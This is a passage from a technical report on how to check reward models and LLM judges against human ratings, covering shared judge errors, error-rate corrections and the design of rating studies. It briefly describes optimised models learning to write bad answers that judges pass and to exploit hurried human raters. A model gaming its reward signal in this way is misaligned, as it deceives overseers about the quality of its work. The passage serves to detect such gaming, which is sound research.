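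A small proxy could be less independent of its reference than the correlation of 0.07 suggests, for two reasons. First, developers often train a small reward model on a larger model's labels, as Gao and colleagues did in 2022. The small model then learns the larger one's mistakes, and comparing the two cannot reveal them. Second, an average correlation can hide errors that judges share on some comparisons. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on 20% of their comparisons, choosing cases in which judges prone to favouring one position had supported the same response. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though their majority decisions became less reliable.

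### A panel of judges

Averaging several references reduces their independent noise but not an error they share. If three references all have k = 0.7, their average still rises by 1.4 when S rises by 2. Averaging lowers k only if some of the references have a lower k.

For judges with equally correlated errors, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

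where n is the number of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. They judged 1,000 items by deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and at that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

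The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error patterns. These methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more independent, but not always more accurate. Adding the five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges on RewardBench from 1.88 to 3.83. But the three judges from different providers were more accurate by themselves (93.3%) than the mixed panel (91.5%). On a safety dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

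Afrin and Shihab tested panels under selection, which is closer to what happens in reward modelling. They used best-of-32 on 120 mathematics problems and checked the selected answers against the correct ones. Compared with single reward models, a panel of five reduced the average overstatement by 0.107 on their calibrated scale and raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. The language model solved only 3% of the problems in a single attempt, so there were few correct answers to select.

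They also compared several ways of combining the five scores. One was *CARE* (2026), a method that estimates hidden influences shared by several judges, such as length or style, and tries to remove them. Another took the lowest of the five scores. None clearly selected more correct answers than the plain average. *CARE* did reduce scoring errors in its own experiments, so it may help where the shared influences are easier to identify.

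### Estimating each judge's error from three

Researchers in other fields can estimate the error of an instrument without knowing the true value, provided that they have three instruments. Meteorologists call the method triple collocation. As *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) explains, it multiplies an instrument's differences from the other two and averages the products. For judges P, G and H, with each score's average removed,

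estimated error variance of P = average of (P − G)(P − H)

True quality cancels in both differences. If the three errors are independent, the products of different errors average to zero, and only the variance of P's error remains.

The method fails when the proxy and the reference share an error. Suppose P includes all of an error S, G includes 0.7 of it, and H includes none. S has a variance of 1, and the independent noise in P, G and H has variances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5.

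| Judge | Share of S | True error variance | Estimated error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| G | 0.7 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| H | 0 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

The estimates put the judges in the wrong order. H has the smallest error but appears to have the largest, because it disagrees with the other two whenever they make the same mistake. G appears to have no error. If H also made the whole shared error, the estimate for P would fall to 0.5, which is only its independent noise.

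The wind study describes the same effect in real data. The weather dataset ERA5 already incorporates measurements from weather balloons and satellites, so comparing it with those sources would make its error appear close to zero. The study therefore leaves ERA5 out of the calculation. Anyone applying the method to language models would need reason to believe that the errors are independent, and the evidence above provides little.

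Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any function of the response to true quality and subtracting the same function from every judge's error. All the scores stay the same, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two situations. For example, a panel that overrates confident answers can give the same scores as one that correctly judges them to be better.

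Additional assumptions can make part of the shared error measurable. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, starts from essentially the same equations for P and G, but with two judges that make the error in full and two references that make unknown fractions of it. Let a be the covariance between the judges, c the covariance between the references, and b₁ and b₂ the covariances of the judges with each reference. Then

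Var(T) = (ac − b₁b₂) / (a + c − b₁ − b₂)

If T and S both have a variance of 1 and the references make 0.7 and 0.2 of the error, the covariances are a = 2, c = 1.14, b₁ = 1.7 and b₂ = 1.2. The formula correctly gives 1, and the two fractions can be calculated from that. But if all four also share another bias with a variance of 0.5, every covariance rises by 0.5 and the formula gives 1.5, because it counts the bias as quality.

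The assumptions also failed in practice. Sunkavalli provides a test of whether judges fit the model, and both real panels failed it. One panel had three human raters, and the other had six language models from different providers. To see what would happen if a researcher used the method despite a failed test, Sunkavalli constructed three references whose errors had known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the shared error. The method estimated these correlations at 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, so the clean reference looked badly contaminated, and the last estimate was impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

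Afrin and Shihab recommend using references that work in different ways, such as a program that checks the final answer and a separate language model. When they compared two model references from different families, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answer and developers most need a reliable reference.

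## Human ratings as the reference

Reward models learn from human preferences, so human ratings are the natural reference. People probably share fewer of a model judge's mistakes than a second model would. But their ratings are expensive and inconsistent, so a developer has to decide how many to buy and how to use them. Worked figures without a named source were calculated for this report.

### Published plots of automatic and human scores

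*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, the study of search results from the first section, plotted GPT-4's relevance scores against those of human experts on a scale from 0 to 3. It reports a bias of about 0.28 and describes GPT-4 as the more lenient judge, but then calls the bias negative. The limits of agreement, −2.1 and 1.62, have a midpoint of −0.24, so the plot must show the human score minus GPT-4's. Reversing the subtraction to P − G makes the gap positive, with limits from −1.62 to 2.1.

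These limits imply a standard deviation of 0.95, nearly a third of the scale. If each point is one judgement, the plot has only 16 possible positions, because each of the two scores takes one of four values. Thousands of judgements then overlap, and a reader can't see a slope. The counts of each score are more informative. GPT-4 gave fewer 0s, more 1s and slightly fewer 3s than people did, which suggests that it scored poor results too high and excellent ones too low.

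*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for a judge that rated how biased chatbots' answers were. People gave higher scores than the judge when the judge's score was low, and slightly lower scores when it was high. Noise in the judge's scores could explain this even if people and the judge used the scale in the same way, because a noisy judge's most extreme scores are partly due to chance.

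In a robotics benchmark, *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026) went further and adjusted the scores before plotting them. They scored videos of robots automatically and asked 30 people to choose between pairs of videos. Each model received 5 points for a win, 3 for a tie and 1 for a loss. The human and automatic rankings of the ten models had a correlation of 0.96.

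The human scores were converted to the automatic scale with a straight line that predicts the automatic score from the human one. The line was fitted separately for each model, using only the other nine, so that no model influenced its own adjustment. The plot of adjusted scores has a bias of 0.002 and limits of agreement of −0.108 and 0.112.

This adjustment removes any constant offset and any straight-line difference in scale, so a bias close to zero was almost guaranteed. Undoing it with the published coefficients gives original human scores from about 0.17 to 0.72, compared with 0.26 to 0.57 for the automatic scores. The printed formula applies the line to the automatic score, but the published results match a line applied to the human score. The slope of the difference against the mean is −0.59 before the adjustment and 0.04 after it.

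The adjustment was still reasonable. A share of wins and an average of marks have no common unit, so the slope of −0.59 may reflect only the choice of units. The scatter that remains after the adjustment is less reassuring than the small bias. The limits of agreement are 0.22 apart, about 70% of the range between the best and worst automatic scores. A developer who tracks a reward model this way needs to keep the line fixed, as with any other change of scale.

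### Two judges that agree with each other

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two small language models used as judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with nine people. They all scored 300 answers from a GPT-2 model on a scale from 0 to 100. The judges' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, but at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score. On average, LLaMA scored the answers 23.0 points higher than people did, and Qwen 9.5 points higher.

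The correlation between the judges is still 0.48 when the human score is held constant, so little of their agreement comes from the quality that people saw. If LLaMA were the proxy and Qwen the reference, their agreement would make both look much more accurate than they are. This is the shared error described in the previous section, here measured against human ratings.

Each judge scored every answer three times, and LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers. Repeated scoring reveals a judge's random error but not a mistake that it makes every time. The average correlation between pairs of human raters was 0.967, which is unusually high for free-text answers, perhaps because many answers from such a small model were obviously bad.

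None of these studies trained a model to raise the automatic score and then collected human ratings again. They show that automatic judges and people can disagree, but not how the disagreement changes under optimisation.

### Proportional bias from a pass/fail judge

A judge can produce proportional bias through ordinary mistakes, without favouring any style. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that correctly passes 90% of good answers and correctly fails 70% of bad ones. If a share θ of the answers is good, the expected pass rate is

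0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

The judge's pass rate overestimates θ, the true share of good answers, when θ is below 0.75 and underestimates it when θ is above 0.75. Most of a weak model's answers are bad, so the judge wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly rejects. The reverse is true for a strong model, because most of its answers are good.

| Share of good answers | Expected pass rate | Difference | Slope against the mean, individual answers |
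|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | +0.22 | +0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 | +0.27 |

From one checkpoint to the next, the judge's pass rate rises by 0.6 points for each point of real improvement. This gives the path a slope of −0.5, so the judge looks increasingly strict as the model improves, even though its error rates stay the same.

The last column shows why a plot of individual pass/fail scores is hard to use. Points can fall in only four positions, and both kinds of mistake have a mean of 0.5. The slope changes sign as the model improves, even though the judge stays the same. With an exact human label on the horizontal axis, the slope is −0.4 throughout, so Taffé's choice of axis works better here.

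Lee and colleagues correct the pass rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p̂ is the judge's pass rate, q₁ is the share of good answers it passes and q₀ is the share of bad answers it fails. In the example, a pass rate of 0.60 gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50, which is correct. A developer estimates q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, a sample of answers with both human labels and the judge's verdicts.

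The number of labels needed depends on the pass rate. With the error rates above and a pass rate of 0.3, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. This case is easy because the estimate is close to zero and the interval stops at zero. At a pass rate of 0.6, the interval is about 0.18 wide with 200 labels split evenly between good and bad answers, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers.

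Using the 200 human labels directly, without the judge, would give an interval about 0.14 wide. In one analysis, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone. Lee and colleagues report in a conference poster that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbots, was accurate enough. For now, people may be more useful for rating the current model's answers than for calibrating a judge.

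### When the judge's error rates change

The correction remains valid if the share of good answers changes, but it assumes that q₀ and q₁ stay the same. Optimisation can make this assumption false, because a model trained against the judge learns to write bad answers that the judge passes.

Suppose training lowers the true share of good answers from 0.50 to 0.45, while the share of bad answers that the judge correctly fails drops from 0.70 to 0.50. The judge's pass rate rises from 0.60 to 0.68. If we correct the pass rate using the old error rates, the estimated share of good answers rises from 0.50 to 0.63, so the correction increases the false improvement from 8 points to 13. Correcting with error rates estimated from new labels would give the right answer, 0.45.

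Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when comparing two different models on biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The table shows different estimates of the accuracy difference.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
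|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made the result much worse than no correction. Estimating them separately avoided the confident mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++, which starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, got the sign right but overstated the difference.

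Fiedler recommends reporting J = q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each model, and the difference in J between the models. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. It was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. A small difference in J does not guarantee that the models can safely share error rates. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet sharing the error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen.

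Checkpoints of one model are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but optimisation pushes their answers towards the judge's weaknesses. Even without optimisation, a judge's errors can depend on how a model produces its answers. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA's average absolute error was 24.3 points on text that GPT-2 sampled more randomly and 32.0 on text it sampled less randomly.

In a simpler correction, the developer has people rate a random sample of the current model's responses, then subtracts the sample's average P − G from the average proxy score of all the responses. PPI++ does the same but adjusts the weight given to the proxy. Lee and colleagues warn that this type of correction fails if the calibration set (the human-rated sample) has a different share of good answers from the responses under evaluation. The developer can avoid this problem by drawing a new random sample from each checkpoint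 instead of reusing an old calibration set.

### Separating the grader from the response

A regression model can estimate several causes of disagreement at once. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out a family of such models for automatic graders. In these regressions, the score depends on the grader, the model that wrote the response and the question. One interaction term shows whether a grader favours a particular model, and another shows whether graders disagree more on some questions.

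For a training run, one could replace the model's identity with the checkpoint:

score level = average + grader effect + checkpoint effect + grader × checkpoint effect

The grader effect is a constant offset between the reward model's scores and human ratings. The checkpoint effect is the change across checkpoints that both share, and the interaction is the change in the gap between them. Adding response length as a predictor would show whether longer responses account for the change in the gap. For ratings on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, Dubois and colleagues use ordered logistic regression, which suits such ratings better than subtraction because it estimates the boundaries between adjacent scores instead of assuming equal steps.

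Their examples use simulated data. In one, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero, which looks like severe disagreement. Most of the disagreement disappeared once they adjusted for each grader's average strictness, so the graders had mainly used different parts of the scale. An agreement statistic that includes such harmless offsets may cause unnecessary alarm about a reward model.

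In real data, the interactions seem modest when nobody is optimising against the judge. In the search study, GPT-4 gave systems built on GPT models an extra 0.032 on one measure of search quality (p = 0.006), but the extra 0.018 on a second measure could have been chance. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that a model judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher, but the difference between these two gaps was not significant (p = 0.07).

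### Why each response needs two ratings

Human ratings contain noise, and noise in the reference tilts the plot. With only one rating per response, a developer cannot measure the noise. If two people rate each response independently, giving G₁ and G₂, then

noise variance of one rating = ½ Var(G₁ − G₂)

The difference between two ratings of the same response contains only the raters' errors, because the true quality cancels. The ratings should come from different people, since one person asked twice may repeat the same mistake.

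Two ratings also help with the problem that neither horizontal axis could solve in the section on the calorie app. If P = α + βT + noise and all the errors are independent, then

β = Cov(P, average of G₁ and G₂) / Cov(G₁, G₂)

Independent noise averages out of both covariances, so this formula gives 1.2 in the hardest case there, where a true β of 1.2 appeared as a slope of −0.20 against G. With 200 responses, the estimate's standard error is about 0.08, so it could detect a proportional bias of 0.20.

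The formula corrects for noisy ratings but not for selection, so a developer should apply it to ordinary samples from each checkpoint rather than to best-of-n winners. β also depends on the units of P, so only changes in β on a fixed scale are informative.

How much people disagree varies greatly between tasks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human ratings of computer code and its documentation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average agreement between two raters was 0.81 for whether a summary of Java code covered its content, but 0.18 for how readable code was. If these figures are treated as correlations, averaging two ratings raises the reliability to 0.90 for summary coverage but only 0.31 for readability. Reaching 0.8 for readability would take about 19 raters.

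Discarding responses that raters disagree about is risky. On summaries with conflicting human ratings, GPT-4-turbo appeared to agree with the typical human rating far better than people agreed with one another. When He and colleagues put a human rater in GPT-4-turbo's place and used the other raters to select the disputed summaries, the human gained a similar advantage, so the selection method could produce this advantage. Filtering could also remove the responses that matter most for over-optimisation, such as a persuasive mistake that one rater noticed and the other missed.

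Disagreement between human raters is better used as a baseline for the proxy's disagreement with them. The developer can plot G₁ − G₂ against the mean of the two human ratings and compare its scatter with that of P − G₁. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* used human–human agreement as a baseline in this way. If the proxy differs from a person no more than a second person does, the scatter is no reason to distrust the proxy.

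He and colleagues made a similar comparison for three recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. On all nine combinations of task and criterion, each model agreed with the typical human rating significantly less than a single human rater did. Human raters therefore still seem to add information that a strong model judge does not, at least for these tasks.

### How many responses to rate

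The standard calculation for a correlation uses Fisher's z, a transformation that makes its sampling error nearly normal. To detect a correlation r between the difference and the mean, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of success,

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r)]² + 3

where atanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For r = 0.2, atanh(r) is 0.203 and n is 194. A correlation of 0.3 would need only 85 responses, and one of 0.1 would need 783. If P and G have similar variances and correlate at 0.7, a correlation of 0.2 on the plot corresponds to a slope of about 0.17.

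The figure of 194 is for testing whether one checkpoint's slope differs from zero. Detecting a change in slope from 0 to 0.2 between two checkpoints takes about 385 responses from each, because both slopes are uncertain.

These figures also assume that responses are independent, but responses to the same prompt are not. If the relevant quantities correlate at 0.3 within a prompt, a developer who uses four responses per prompt needs 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many responses in total, or about 370. Raters' time is usually better spent on one response per prompt.

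The bootstrap can give a valid interval in either case. The program draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses and ratings for each chosen prompt, recalculates the slope, and repeats this several thousand times. If the same prompts appear at every checkpoint, it should use the same draw for all of them, so that easy and hard prompts affect every checkpoint equally. Fiedler likewise recommends matching the resampling to the design of the evaluation. Tiwari resampled individual answers, although each question had three, so the published intervals may be too narrow.

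Testing every checkpoint also creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Dividing the 5% threshold by ten in advance compensates for this, but raises the requirement from 194 responses per checkpoint to about 327. He and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Its standard version requires all the results first, so it is better suited to reviewing results after training than to deciding whether to stop training early.

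With two ratings for each response, ten checkpoints would require about 6,500 ratings. Tiwari collected 2,700 for a single snapshot of a small model, so the expense is substantial but not unreasonable. A developer can also use the same ratings to test directly whether quality has fallen. If the scores of two checkpoints on the same prompt correlate at 0.5, about 200 prompts are enough to detect a drop of 0.2 standard deviations in the average human score. That test doesn't require estimating a slope, and a developer with a limited budget should probably run it first.

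### Collecting the ratings

Raters should not know which checkpoint wrote a response or what score the reward model gave it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* finds that users' ratings of language models reflect expectations more than performance, so a rater who expects a later checkpoint to be better may rate it higher. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of how models forecast events, hid the model's identity and the automatic judge's scores from the people who checked its reasoning on 170 events.

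Raters' standards may drift over time. If they see all the early responses in one week and all the late ones in another, the drift would look like a change in the model, even with the labels hidden. Mixing responses from several checkpoints in random order prevents this. When ratings have to guide a run that is still in progress, the developer can include the same starting-model responses in every batch. Because these responses stay the same, a change in their average rating means the raters' standards have changed.

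The responses should be a random sample of what the current model writes under the settings the developer intends to use. If the developer also buys extra ratings of the responses with the highest proxy scores, to look for rare exploits, it should analyse those ratings separately or give them less weight in the averages.

### Mistakes that raters share

Comparing two people's ratings reveals only the errors that differ between them. If both raters give the same extra credit for a confident tone, that credit cancels in G₁ − G₂ and adds to Cov(G₁, G₂), so it is counted as quality. Close agreement between people therefore doesn't prove that their ratings are accurate, and the same is true of judges. Tiwari's nine raters, with their correlation of 0.967, could all have been wrong in the same way.

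Such errors are especially easy to miss in RLHF. The reward model learns from human choices, so it may learn the raters' mistakes along with their preferences. If similar people then check the trained model under the same instructions and time pressure, P and G share those mistakes, and the plot may not show them.

A more careful reference can expose some of these mistakes. The developer could give specialists enough time to check each factual claim in a subset of responses against outside sources, then compare their ratings with the quick ones. The quick rating serves as P and the careful one as G. If the quick ratings exceed the careful ones by a growing margin from one checkpoint to the next, the model may be learning to exploit its raters. Specialists make mistakes too, but they are less likely to be misled by a response that impresses a hurried rater, because they look up the answer.
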